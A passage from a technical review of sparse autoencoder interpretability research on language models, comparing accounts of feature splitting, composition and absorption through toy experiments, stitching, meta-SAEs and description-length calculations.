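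Even consistent sums would not fully settle whether the finer features are combinations of simpler ones. Bricken and colleagues think that features with similar effects get similar directions. Moving from algebra to topology changes the likely next words in much the same way after "the" as after "a", so their account could also produce roughly equal differences between the directions.

The two accounts also explain clusters differently. Under the composition account, the latents in a cluster are alike because they share a part, and the parts of a fine latent must often occur together in text. Under the 2023 conjecture, these latents are alike because they have similar functions in the model, and their components need not occur anywhere else. An SAE should learn common fine latents before rare ones under both accounts, so the frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet is not evidence for one over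 the other.

### Toy models with known features

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument on artificial data. Each input had one of two x features and one of two y features. A small network compressed the strengths of these four features into two dimensions, placing x₁ opposite x₂ on one axis and y₁ opposite y₂ on the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on these two-dimensional activation vectors.

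In the first dataset, the x and y features in each input had equal strength. The SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions, which each represent a pair such as x₂ with y₁. Only one of five runs with the same settings found any of the original features. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly.

Commenters objected that these SAEs had not failed. If the strengths are always equal, every activation vector lies on a diagonal, so nothing in the data identifies the axes as the true features. Anders accepted this criticism of the first dataset. When the strengths vary independently, the diagonals still have a small advantage, because for four latents that reconstruct the data exactly, L1 averages about 0.94 with the diagonals and 1 with the axes.

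In the third and most informative test, 75% of inputs contained just one feature. Those inputs lie on the axes, so the data now contain evidence of the original features. The SAEs found these features more often, but not reliably. By the same calculation, L1 now averages about 0.63 with the axes and 0.77 with the diagonals, so the correct solution has the lower penalty. If the SAEs had four latents, some of their failures probably came from training runs that got stuck. Till noticed a similar problem in the first dataset, where many SAEs did not reach the diagonal solution that would have minimised their loss.

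The experiments therefore support Till's argument when most inputs contain a combination. They also suggest that the loss is not always the cause of a wrong feature. Neither result shows how often a language model's features occur alone.

### Penalising overlapping directions

Till proposed adding a term to the loss that penalises latents for having similar decoder directions, such as the sum of the absolute cosine similarities of all pairs. If the true features are close to perpendicular, an SAE trained with this term should reconstruct about as well as an ordinary SAE and find features that the ordinary one missed. If the true features lie in tight clusters, its reconstruction should be much worse.

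A commenter on Till's post tried this on a one-layer model with a dictionary of 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score was slightly lower with the penalty (0.828, with about 18 latents active) than without it (0.846, with about 17). This was a single quick run, and the scores do not measure whether the new latents were any simpler.

Anders and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty in their toy model, and neither helped. The four diagonals meet at the same angles as the four axes, so a penalty on overlap is the same for the pairs as for the original features.

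Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests in *OrtSAE*. At each training step, their method divides the latents into random groups, finds each latent's highest cosine similarity with another latent in its group, and penalises the square of that value. Comparing latents only within groups makes the computation grow linearly with the number of latents rather than quadratically.

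They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents and compared them with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs. These results are for layer 20 of two language models, with 70 latents active on average:

| Model | SAE | Variance explained | Mean cosine to nearest latent | Composition rate | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
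| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

The composition rate measures how well a second, smaller SAE can rebuild the decoder directions from a few shared parts. The absorption rate measures a related fault that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues identified in *A is for Absorption* (2024), in which a broad latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the main setting in the paper, the composition rate fell by 15% and the absorption rate by 65%.

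The reconstruction results support Till's view. Forcing the latents apart reduced explained variance by less than one percentage point in both models, whereas he expected a large loss if the true features were clustered. The fall in composition is weaker evidence because it partly follows from the method. Directions that barely overlap have few parts in common, whatever they mean, so they are hard for a second SAE to rebuild from shared parts.

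Korznikov and colleagues also looked for new features and found that 9% of the OrtSAE latents had no BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity of 0.2 or more, while only 1.5% of the BatchTopK latents lacked such a match among the OrtSAE latents. In one example, an ordinary latent that fired only on "Queen" was close to the sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royalty. Till suggested looking for sums of this kind. But the researchers selected examples that OrtSAE latents could rebuild almost exactly, so this one shows that such sums exist but not how common they are.

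Some evidence also suggests that overlap is a symptom of mixing. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data and varied the number of latents that could be active at once. The decoder directions overlapped least when this number matched the true number of active features. When it was too low or too high, the latents mixed several features. Some SAEs with mixed latents even reconstructed the data better than one with the correct features, so the slightly worse reconstruction in the OrtSAE experiments does not mean that OrtSAE's features are worse.

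Even if penalizing overlap between SAE directions barely worsens reconstruction, this does not establish that the model's own features are nearly perpendicular, since many different dictionaries may fit the activation vectors about equally well. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) also trains SAEs with a penalty on the overlap of every pair of directions. In all such work, the penalty guarantees some of the separation that the researchers then observe.

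To target combinations more directly, *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises latents whose directions a small second dictionary can rebuild from a few shared parts, rather than every similar pair. This is closer to Till's definition, but the penalty would probably also apply to a tight cluster of distinct features, because they share most of their direction.

### Training on the model's output

Another way to test whether fine distinctions matter is to train the SAE on how its reconstructions affect the rest of the model. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the activation vectors at one layer of GPT-2 small with the SAE's reconstructions and ran the rest of the model as usual. They trained the SAE to keep the model's predictions close to the originals, with an L1 penalty but no reward for accurate reconstruction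 at that layer. They trained a second version to also match the model's original activation vectors at later layers.

At layer 6, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token to preserve the model's predictions about as well as the pure end-to-end SAE did with 28 and the second version did with 37. The end-to-end dictionaries were also more orthogonal. The average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 lower in the pure end-to-end SAE than in the ordinary SAE, and 0.04 lower in the second version.

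Ordinary SAEs therefore seem to use many latents to reconstruct details that hardly affect the model's predictions. This weakens the case for treating every fine latent as one of the model's features, but it does not show that the fine latents are combinations. If Bricken and colleagues are right that clustered features have nearly the same effects, an end-to-end SAE could merge them with little change to the model's predictions, which would make its dictionary more orthogonal.

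The larger drop in similarity is also harder to interpret. Two pure end-to-end SAEs with different random seeds learned quite different features, and their reconstructions led to different activation vectors in later layers. These SAEs may produce the same output through different computations. The second version was consistent across seeds and stayed closer to the original computation, but its dictionary was only slightly more orthogonal than the ordinary one.

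### Could the clusters be real?

The fine latents for "the" seem to support the argument from similar jobs, which is the main defence of the conjecture, but their different predictions don't require a separate feature for each subject. In a one-layer model, the contributions of different features to a token's score roughly add together. If "the" raises the scores of nouns and a gravitation context raises the scores of physics terms, "Lagrangian" gets both increases and ranks near the top.

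The " P" latents could be a better case for basic fine features. Suppose the current token is " P" in a text about statistics, and the next token should be "oisson". Neither a general statistics feature nor a general " P" feature should raise the score of "oisson" by itself. Something has to respond to the two together, and an MLP block can compute this because it is nonlinear. The resulting direction need not be the sum of a " P" direction and a statistics direction, so it could be atomic in Till's sense even though people describe it with two concepts.

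One way to test an individual fine latent is to compare its effect on the next token with the sum of the effects of its suspected parts. If the two are about equal, the combination adds little. If they differ, the model has probably computed something new. The answer may well vary between clusters.

A commenter on Till's post accepted that SAEs split features too finely, but argued that this is better than leaving unrelated features mixed together, because researchers can still trace a model's computation when a feature is in pieces. Till agreed with much of this, but pointed out that the extra combinations use up latents. Regrouping the pieces of a common feature doesn't recover a rare feature that the dictionary has omitted.

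### Is there a list of basic features at all?

Both accounts assume that the model has a definite set of basic features. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, questions this. He accepts what he calls the weak hypothesis, that models represent some things as directions. The strong hypothesis is that they represent everything this way. If that is true, and each direction has one meaning people can understand, then a long enough list of features would completely describe the model.

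One of Till's objections is that there may be no natural stopping point when we break concepts down. "Dog" seems simple, but it covers many breeds, and it isn't clear whether a model should have a feature for dogs, for greyhounds or for both. The composition account has the same problem, since topology, which Till treats as a simple feature in his example, could itself combine mathematics with something narrower.

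Smith also argues that a direction can have a clear function without a clear meaning. A program that repeats a step may count the repetitions, but that count does not have to correspond to anything in its input or output. A language model could use similar internal variables, and we could not learn their purpose by examining the text on which a latent fires.

Finally, a model may have knowledge that no feature represents. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith gives the example of how a knight moves in chess. A network could look up an explicit version of the rule, or it could use heuristics that together produce legal moves. In the second case the knowledge is real, but no direction represents it, and a wider SAE would not find one. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that SAEs are more useful for exploration than for finding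 a model's true variables.

The atomic-feature theory of Peng and colleagues, by contrast, predicts that latents in small SAEs should persist in larger ones. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports this pattern in two embedding models, where larger SAEs recovered a growing set of stable features. This is evidence against a version of the composition account in which combinations replace nearly all the simple latents. It is weaker evidence that the stable latents are atomic, because a very common combination could also persist.

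### When is a split worth making?

Even without knowing the true features, we can ask whether a split gives a shorter description. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending someone the activations of an SAE and count the bits needed, which they call the description length. Among SAEs that reconstruct equally well, they prefer the one with the shortest description length.

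Their main example has two features, A and B, each either on or off. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can split them into three latents that never fire together: A alone, B alone, and both. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of A and B, and p_AB the probability that both are on. If the features ever occur together, the split lowers the average L0 from p_A + p_B to p_A + p_B − p_AB.

To find the description length, they add up the entropies of the latents. For a latent that fires with probability p, the entropy is

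H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the average number of bits needed to report whether a latent with firing probability p fired. The two-latent description takes H(p_A) + H(p_B) bits, and the three-latent one takes H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB) bits.

Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together on 1%. The description then takes 0.938 bits per input with two features, A and B, and 0.954 bits if they are split into three: A alone, B alone, and both together. The split is therefore not worth making, although it lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, the split reduces the description to 0.685 bits. The two descriptions are equally long when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs.

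The criterion also penalises dictionaries that are too wide. Describing an active latent takes bits for its strength and bits to identify it, and identifying it takes more bits in a larger dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the upper bound L0 × (B + log₂ D), where L0 is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the total number of latents. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, this gives about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 entries of the activation vector directly.

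At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The paper gives its description length as 13,993 bits, but the paper's formula gives about 2,006. The higher figure seems to come from multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, although the comparison slightly favors it because it captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two capture all of it.

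The researchers also compared SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits, keeping the reconstruction error the same. The narrowest had latents for small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. The widest had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description had a width between these two, and its latents looked like pen strokes, which it could reuse in different digits.

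By this standard, "the" in topology is probably a poor split. "The" is common in most kinds of English prose, so knowing that a text is about topology barely helps predict whether the next token is "the". Two latents would describe the data more briefly than three, even though the third would lower L0. But description length depends on how often features occur together, not on what the model does with them. The same standard could rule out a latent for " P" in statistics, even if the model computes that combination and uses it to predict the next token.

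## Do narrow dictionaries miss information, and can wide ones be broken down further?

Leask and colleagues tested two of their three conditions for canonical units, completeness and atomicity. They tested completeness by moving latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one and checking whether the reconstruction improved. They tested atomicity by checking whether the decoder directions of a wide SAE broke down into shared parts.

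Most of their SAEs reconstruct activation vectors from the residual stream of GPT-2 small, just before layer 8. These eight SAEs range in width from 768 to 98,304, each twice as wide as the one before. They had the same sparsity penalty and amount of training text, so the differences between them should come mostly from width.

### Moving a latent into another SAE

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one contribution from each active latent, so a latent can move from one SAE to another without conversion. In a method they call stitching, the researchers add the latent's contribution on each input to the narrow SAE's reconstruction. The contribution is f d, where f is the latent's activation and d is its decoder direction.

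Let r be the narrow SAE's error on that input, x − x̂. If d has length 1, adding the latent changes the squared error by

‖r − f d‖² − ‖r‖² = f² − 2f (r · d)

The error falls only when r · d is greater than f/2, meaning the narrow SAE was missing more than half of what the latent contributes. If the narrow SAE already reconstructs all of that contribution, r · d is zero and the error rises by f², because the stitched reconstruction now includes the contribution twice.

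Leask and colleagues call latents that add information missing from the narrow SAE novel latents, and those that mostly repeat what it already has reconstruction latents. Their example of a novel latent, from the SAE of width 1,536, fires on "make sure". *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the same experiments by Bussmann and Leask, lists this latent's nearest neighbours in the SAE of width 768. The closest fires on words like "suggest" and "report" (cosine similarity 0.35). Of the next two, both at about 0.30, one fires on words like "surely" and the other on words like "protect". None of the three is a broader version of the "make sure" latent.

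Both SAEs reconstruct inputs with "make sure" less accurately than other inputs, but the difference is larger for the narrow one. Its squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the wider SAE (from 2.23 to 2.52). The narrow dictionary seems to omit much of this feature rather than summarise it.

### Sorting latents by cosine similarity

Testing every possible combination of latents would take too much computation, so the researchers use a shortcut. They find each wide latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the narrow SAE, and count the wide latent as novel if that similarity is below 0.7.

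For the step from 768 to 1,536 latents, Bussmann and Leask checked the shortcut by adding each of the 1,536 latents to the narrow SAE individually:

| Effect on squared error | Novel (cosine up to 0.7) | Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 628 | 281 |
| Rises | 29 | 598 |

The shortcut agrees with the direct test for 80% of latents. Nearly all the latents it labels novel lower the error, but so do about a third of the others. If every latent that lowers the error were counted, 59% of latents would have something to add.

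Bussmann and Leask describe the threshold of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary, but a simple case suggests why the effect changes near there. Suppose the activation vector is f d, and the only narrow latent that responds has a direction with cosine similarity c to d. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best reconstruction with that latent leaves an error r with r · d = f(1 − c²). This is greater than f/2 only if c² is below 1/2, or c is below about 0.71.

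If k perpendicular narrow latents respond, each with cosine similarity c to d, the condition becomes kc² < 1/2, so the threshold for c falls as k grows. With three narrow latents it is about 0.41. This may help explain why Leask and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.4 for two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Several latents in the narrow SAE might together cover most of a wide latent even though none of them closely matches it. But the Gemma SAEs also differ from the GPT-2 ones in model and width, so this is only one possible explanation.

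### The path from 768 latents to 12,288

Adding a reconstruction latent to the narrow SAE usually increases the error, so the researchers use these latents to replace narrow ones instead. They link a narrow latent to a wide one whenever their cosine similarity exceeds the threshold. The links divide the latents into connected groups, and the researchers replace the narrow latents in each group with the wide ones. Some groups are a single pair, such as two latents for the word "with" that have a cosine similarity of 0.99. In others, one narrow latent links to several wide ones, as in feature splitting.

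By adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups, the researchers can change a narrow SAE into the next wider one step by step. They did this for four doublings:

| Width | Average L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |

Within each doubling, adding the novel latents raises L0, and the swaps lower it on average. The 657 novel latents in the first doubling reduce the error by almost 10%, out of a total reduction of 18%. The swaps must therefore account for much of the rest, even though most of them raise the error slightly when made individually. A few swaps that greatly reduce the error may outweigh the others, or the swaps may reduce it more when made together.

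Individual swaps almost always lower L0 and usually make the error slightly worse, as we would expect if one wide latent replaces several simpler ones that used to fire together. This supports the composition account, because splitting a merged cluster of mutually exclusive features should instead lower the error and leave L0 unchanged, as in the earlier calculation. However, L0 could also fall if a broad latent fires weakly on many irrelevant inputs where its more specific replacements do not.

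The weekday latents are one group that fits the summary picture well. The narrowest SAE has a single latent for weekdays, while the SAE of width 49,152 has latents for individual days. In a comment on their post, the researchers noted that the weekday latent's direction is close to the mean of the directions for the days. A merged latent should have this direction if the narrow SAE is summarising a cluster.

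### The share of novel latents at each doubling

In the first doubling, 657 of the 1,536 latents are novel, or 43%, although the introduction to Bussmann and Leask's post puts the share at about 35%. Another of their experiments allows an estimate for greater widths. They started with the narrowest SAE and went through the wider ones in order, adding every latent with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything collected so far. They called the result Frankenstein's SAE. The sizes that they report imply these shares:

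| SAEs that supplied the latents | Latents examined | Latents added | Share added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 657 | 43% |
| 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 | 21,504 | 9,060 | 42% |
| 24,576 and 49,152 | 73,728 | 29,729 | 40% |

The share hardly changes, but after the first row it doesn't exactly measure how much is new compared with the previous width, because the stitched dictionary leaves out reconstruction latents. A wide latent can therefore count as new even if the previous SAE had a close match for it.

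Some latents would look novel even without a change in width, because two training runs never give identical dictionaries. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size and found matches above 0.7 for 94% of latents, so variation between runs explains little of the 43%. It may explain more of the novelty in very wide SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features were shared across runs of a 131,000-latent SAE for Llama 3 8B (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2026).

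The stitched dictionary with 40,214 latents also reconstructs the activation vectors better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. This comparison is biased in its favor, because far more of its latents are active at once. A smaller stitched dictionary with 10,485 latents has an average L0 (the number of active latents) of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288 latents. For this reason, a commenter advised judging error and L0 together. Still, higher L0 can't fully explain why novel latents help, since adding redundant ones also raises L0 but usually increases the error.

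### Missing features and poorly summarised ones

These results are good evidence that the narrower GPT-2 SAEs are incomplete. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, a workshop version of the work, reports the same two categories of latent in Pythia-410M, another small language model. It concludes that researchers may be using SAEs that lack features crucial to the task they are studying.

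However, a latent could also count as novel because it belongs to a loose cluster that the narrow dictionary summarised badly, rather than because the narrow dictionary ignored its feature. By the formula given earlier, a latent that merges three features has a squared cosine similarity below 1/2 with each of them if their pairwise cosine is below 0.25. For a hundred features, this threshold rises to about 0.49. Each feature in such a cluster would count as novel, even though the narrow SAE had a latent for the group. "Make sure" is a more convincing case of omission because its nearest neighbours are so far away.

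A combination of narrow latents can also fall below the threshold and be counted as novel. If a wide latent is an equal mixture of three perpendicular narrow ones, its cosine similarity with each is only 0.58. Adding it to the narrow SAE would raise the error, because the narrow SAE already represents all three parts. In the first doubling, only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised the error, so such mixtures are probably rare there. Combinations should be more common at greater widths, and the shares of around 40% are based on cosine similarity alone.

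Incompleteness at these widths is little evidence for or against the convergence claim. But the "make sure" example, like the earthquake latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, is evidence that some fine latents have no coarse counterpart.

### An SAE trained on decoder directions

To test whether SAE latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an existing one. The meta-SAE rebuilds each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, with four active on average. The dictionary is far too small to store every direction separately. Each meta-latent helps rebuild about 85 directions on average, so it has to capture something those directions have in common.

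The latents of the wide SAE share a lot of structure. The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of their decoder directions. If all the directions were random, the best four out of 2,304 would capture only about 5% of any other direction in a 768-dimensional space.

The best-known example is a latent for references to Albert Einstein. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier post on the same work, lists the meta-latents that rebuild it and, for comparison, the closest latents in an ordinary SAE of width 3,072:

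| Meta-latents for Einstein | Activation | Closest latents at width 3,072 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Economics, maths or physics | 0.39 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| Astronomical terms | 0.25 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| German names and words | 0.21 | Germany and Germans | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
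| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 |

A latent for rugby breaks down into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with "R", and activities or processes in general. The post describes its further examples as slightly cherry-picked, and some are less neat. For instance, a latent for democratic principles and social equality draws on a meta-latent for "themes of personal development". The most common meta-latent, active on 2% of the directions, has no clear meaning.

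For a broader check, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini write a description of each latent and meta-latent. They gave it the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right for 73% of a random sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is fairly easy, because the four wrong answers were random latents. A description like "science and scientists" might be enough to pick Einstein from four unrelated topics. Choosing between Einstein, Newton and Edison would be a better test of whether all the meta-latents are right.

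### What the overlap with narrow SAEs shows

Many meta-latents closely resemble latents from the SAE of width 3,072. The researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest directions from ordinary narrow SAEs and retrained its encoder. The modified meta-SAE reconstructed the data only slightly less well. They concluded that the latents of large SAEs are compositions of the latents of smaller ones.

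The summary picture predicts this overlap too. Suppose the 49,152 directions form 2,304 tight clusters of about 21 each, with no composition involved. The meta-SAE has one meta-latent per cluster and would place it at the centre, where a narrow SAE would also place its merged latent, so the two dictionaries would look alike. If the directions in each cluster had an average cosine similarity of 0.53, a single meta-latent per direction would explain about 55% of their squared length. The overlap and the 55% figure are therefore consistent with both accounts.

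Like any other SAE's training, a meta-SAE's training favours whatever dictionary rebuilds the directions from the fewest parts, whether or not the model uses those parts. The post acknowledges that meta-latents may themselves be common combinations of something simpler, and that a meta-SAE as wide as the original SAE would just learn the original latents again. A commenter argued that one could train a small, lossy meta-SAE even on an ideal dictionary, as long as ignoring rare features added little error. One reply was that an ideal dictionary's features would share no structure for a meta-SAE to find, though such a dictionary might be neither possible nor desirable.

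Breaking a latent down into other directions also doesn't show which directions are more basic. Specific latents can be broken down into broad ones, but the narrow SAE's weekday latent is roughly the average of the latents for individual days, so the reverse is possible too.

The Einstein latent is harder to explain as one member of a tight cluster, because science, Germany and the letter E would not normally belong to the same group. Its closest neighbours in its own dictionary, which include latents for "physics", "astronomer", and famous scientists and philosophers, are also not very close to it. None has a cosine similarity with it above 0.50. The Einstein latent and the reconstruction latents that link to several narrow latents do not fit a tree of ever finer clusters, and neither do the merging latents in Bricken and colleagues' graph.

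Another comparison in the post suggests that the meta-SAE finds more than cluster centres. The researchers linked two latents of the wide SAE whenever they shared a meta-latent. They then made an equal number of links between latents that were both similar to the same latent in the SAE of width 3,072. Only about 29% of the links were the same in both sets. The overlap should be much higher if both methods recovered the same tight clusters, although it is unclear how well two ordinary narrow SAEs would agree with each other.

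The "talk" latents show how a latent can split by adding meta-latents. These meta-latents come from a single meta-SAE trained on the directions from all eight SAEs. At width 24,576, a latent for "talk" uses one meta-latent, for talking and speaking. At width 49,152, it splits into seven latents. The latent for "talk" as a noun adds a meta-latent for verbs used as nouns, and the latent for "Talk" at the start of a sentence adds one for imperatives. These added meta-latents apply to many verbs, so they resemble the recurring differences that Till suggested looking for. But "talk" may have its own meta-latent partly because similar latents appear in several of the eight SAEs, which gives them more weight in the training data.

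A latent with several unrelated parts could still be one of the model's own features. Bricken and colleagues would expect the directions for Einstein and for German names to overlap if both make some of the same next words more likely, whether or not the model builds one from the other. The composition account instead attributes the overlap to the sparsity penalty, since mentions of Einstein nearly always come with "German" and "physicist".

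The unexplained 45% of the variance may also include something specific to each latent. A direction with 55% of its squared length explained is about 42 degrees from its reconstruction. If the six meta-latents for Einstein were perpendicular, they would account for only about 37% of that latent's direction. The rest could be unique to Einstein or break down further with a larger meta-dictionary.

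### Changing what GPT-2 predicts about Tokyo

Intervening on the model gives more direct evidence about whether the parts have separate effects. In the post's informal case study of GPT-2, replacing the wide SAE's Tokyo latent with its Paris latent changed the model's predictions for Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency. All four changed to the answers for Paris.

They then edited the Tokyo latent by removing its meta-latents for cities, names starting with T, and Japan, and adding one from the Paris latent for features of Romance languages, such as accents. After this edit, GPT-2 favoured French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia. This suggests that some attributes inside a city latent can be separated.

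Other results were less convincing. In the successful edit, Japan's lead over France in log probability fell from 5.8 to 1.0, so the model's answer for the country almost changed. Adding a meta-latent for the letters "-us" instead moved Tokyo to France, which is hard to explain if the meta-latents' labels are accurate. The researchers also found these edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and some combinations might change some of the answers by chance.

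### Later work with meta-SAEs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses meta-SAEs to compare ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activation vectors using only the latents it contains. At the largest width, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions in the BatchTopK SAEs and 42% in the Matryoshka SAEs. The structure shared among decoder directions grew with width in the BatchTopK SAEs but stayed roughly constant in the Matryoshka SAEs.

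Changing the training method therefore removes some of the shared structure, which is evidence that part of it comes from the SAE rather than the model. The growth with width also fits the prediction that wider dictionaries contain more combinations. But much of the structure remains in the Matryoshka SAEs, and a meta-SAE cannot distinguish leftover combinations from real similarities between features.

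*MetaSAEs* trains the two SAEs together, using the penalty described earlier. In GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5%. An automated interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%. The paper also reports a higher interpretability score in Gemma 2 9B, but from SAEs that had not finished training.

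At the highest penalty setting, the correlations increased and the reconstruction error was 13 to 20% higher than in an ordinary SAE. The paper attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even where their overlap reflected real structure in the data. If so, some shared parts are not artefacts that better training should remove.

The paper's examples also make it less clear what counts as an atomic latent. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", and joint training produced separate latents for its meanings "excessively" and "also". These more atomic latents are more specific than the original, whereas the parts of the Einstein latent are more general. Both new latents had lower interpretability scores (0.68 and 0.17) than the original (0.73), even though splitting "too" by meaning seems sensible. *MetaSAEs* also acknowledges that Einstein may still be a good use of a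 dictionary entry.

### Choosing a width for the task

Leask and colleagues showed that, at the widths they tested, a narrow SAE can lack information and a wide one can contain latents with interpretable shared parts. Their conclusion that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features is broader than this evidence. They studied only two small language models and no SAE as wide as those for Claude 3 Sonnet, and they left open whether canonical units exist at all.

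They advise choosing the width to suit the task, and trying several. Bricken and colleagues' view that the exact width matters little is still reasonable for someone who wants an overview of a model, but an investigator who needs the "make sure" feature will not find a coarse version of it at width 768.

Leask and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 SAEs on practical tasks. In one, they used a simple classifier to detect a property of a text from the activation of a single latent, such as the sentiment of an Amazon review. The best width varied across the eight datasets, and widening the dictionary did not reliably help. In another, they removed up to 50 latents associated with one category and measured whether this disrupted detection of that category but not others. Scores tended to fall as the dictionaries widened, though not at every step. A wide SAE may spread a category over so many latents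 that removing 50 leaves much of it in place.

The results don't provide a rule for predicting the best width, so a researcher who follows the advice still has to compare several SAEs on the task itself, or on a similar one where the right answer is known.

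## Why do broad features stop firing on some of their own cases?

A researcher who uses one latent to detect a property of a text, as Leask and colleagues did with review sentiment, needs it to fire whenever the property is present, but many broad latents miss some cases. For example, a latent can fire on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short". Chanin and colleagues identified this problem, which is called feature absorption. In this example, a latent for the word "short" includes the broad latent's direction in its own, so the broad latent doesn't fire.

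In absorption, a broad latent keeps its apparent meaning but doesn't fire on some of the cases it should cover. Other latents fire on those cases, and their labels don't mention the broad feature. Under the summary picture, a wider dictionary should instead either keep the broad latent and add finer ones below it, or split it into parts that together cover the same cases.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

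Absorption happens when features form a hierarchy, meaning that one feature (the child) never occurs without another (the parent). For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "short" because the word "short" always starts with S.

Suppose the parent and child have perpendicular directions p and c, both of length 1, and each has strength 1 when present. An SAE with two latents can represent them in two ways:

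| Activation vector | One latent per feature | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| p (parent only) | Parent latent fires | Parent latent fires |
| p + c (both) | Parent and child latents fire | Only the child latent fires, with a direction along p + c |

Both reconstruct every input exactly, but absorption needs only one active latent when the child is present.

Till's combined latent took the place of another feature, because its two parts also occurred separately and still needed their own latents. Here, a child feature never occurs without its parent, so two latents are enough, one for the parent alone and one for the parent and child together. Combining them requires no extra latent and loses no accuracy, and even a very small sparsity penalty favours it.

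Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss also falls at every intermediate step. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. When both features are present, the parent latent fires with strength 1 − δ and the child latent adds c + δp. The sum is always p + c. If the parent occurs alone with probability p₁₀ and together with the child with probability p₁₁, the average L1 is

p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ)

which falls steadily as δ rises. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, and this exaggerates the saving. If every direction has length 1, as in the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, L1 on inputs with both features is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). It falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, but it still falls all the way, so the conclusion holds.

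Judging dictionaries by description length, as Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed, doesn't remove the incentive for absorption either. If the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, reporting which latents fired takes about 1.10 bits per input with separate latents and 1.01 with absorption. Absorption shortens the description whenever the parent occurs on less than half of the inputs.

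### A toy model with one dependent feature

To test whether training finds this solution, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activation vectors from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always with strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these vectors.

When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The next test differed only in that feature 1 never occurred without feature 0, though it still occurred on 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction but no longer fired when feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 now had a decoder direction that combined features 0 and 1. Features 2 and 3 remained independent, and the SAE still recovered them perfectly.

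Sometimes the parent latent fires weakly instead of going silent, which the paper calls partial absorption. The child latent adds the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio, so when the researchers let the parent feature's strength vary, it could no longer supply exactly the right amount of the parent direction. The parent latent supplied the shortfall. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the parent feature occurred alone. When the parent feature's strength fell to 0.75, the parent latent did not fire at all.

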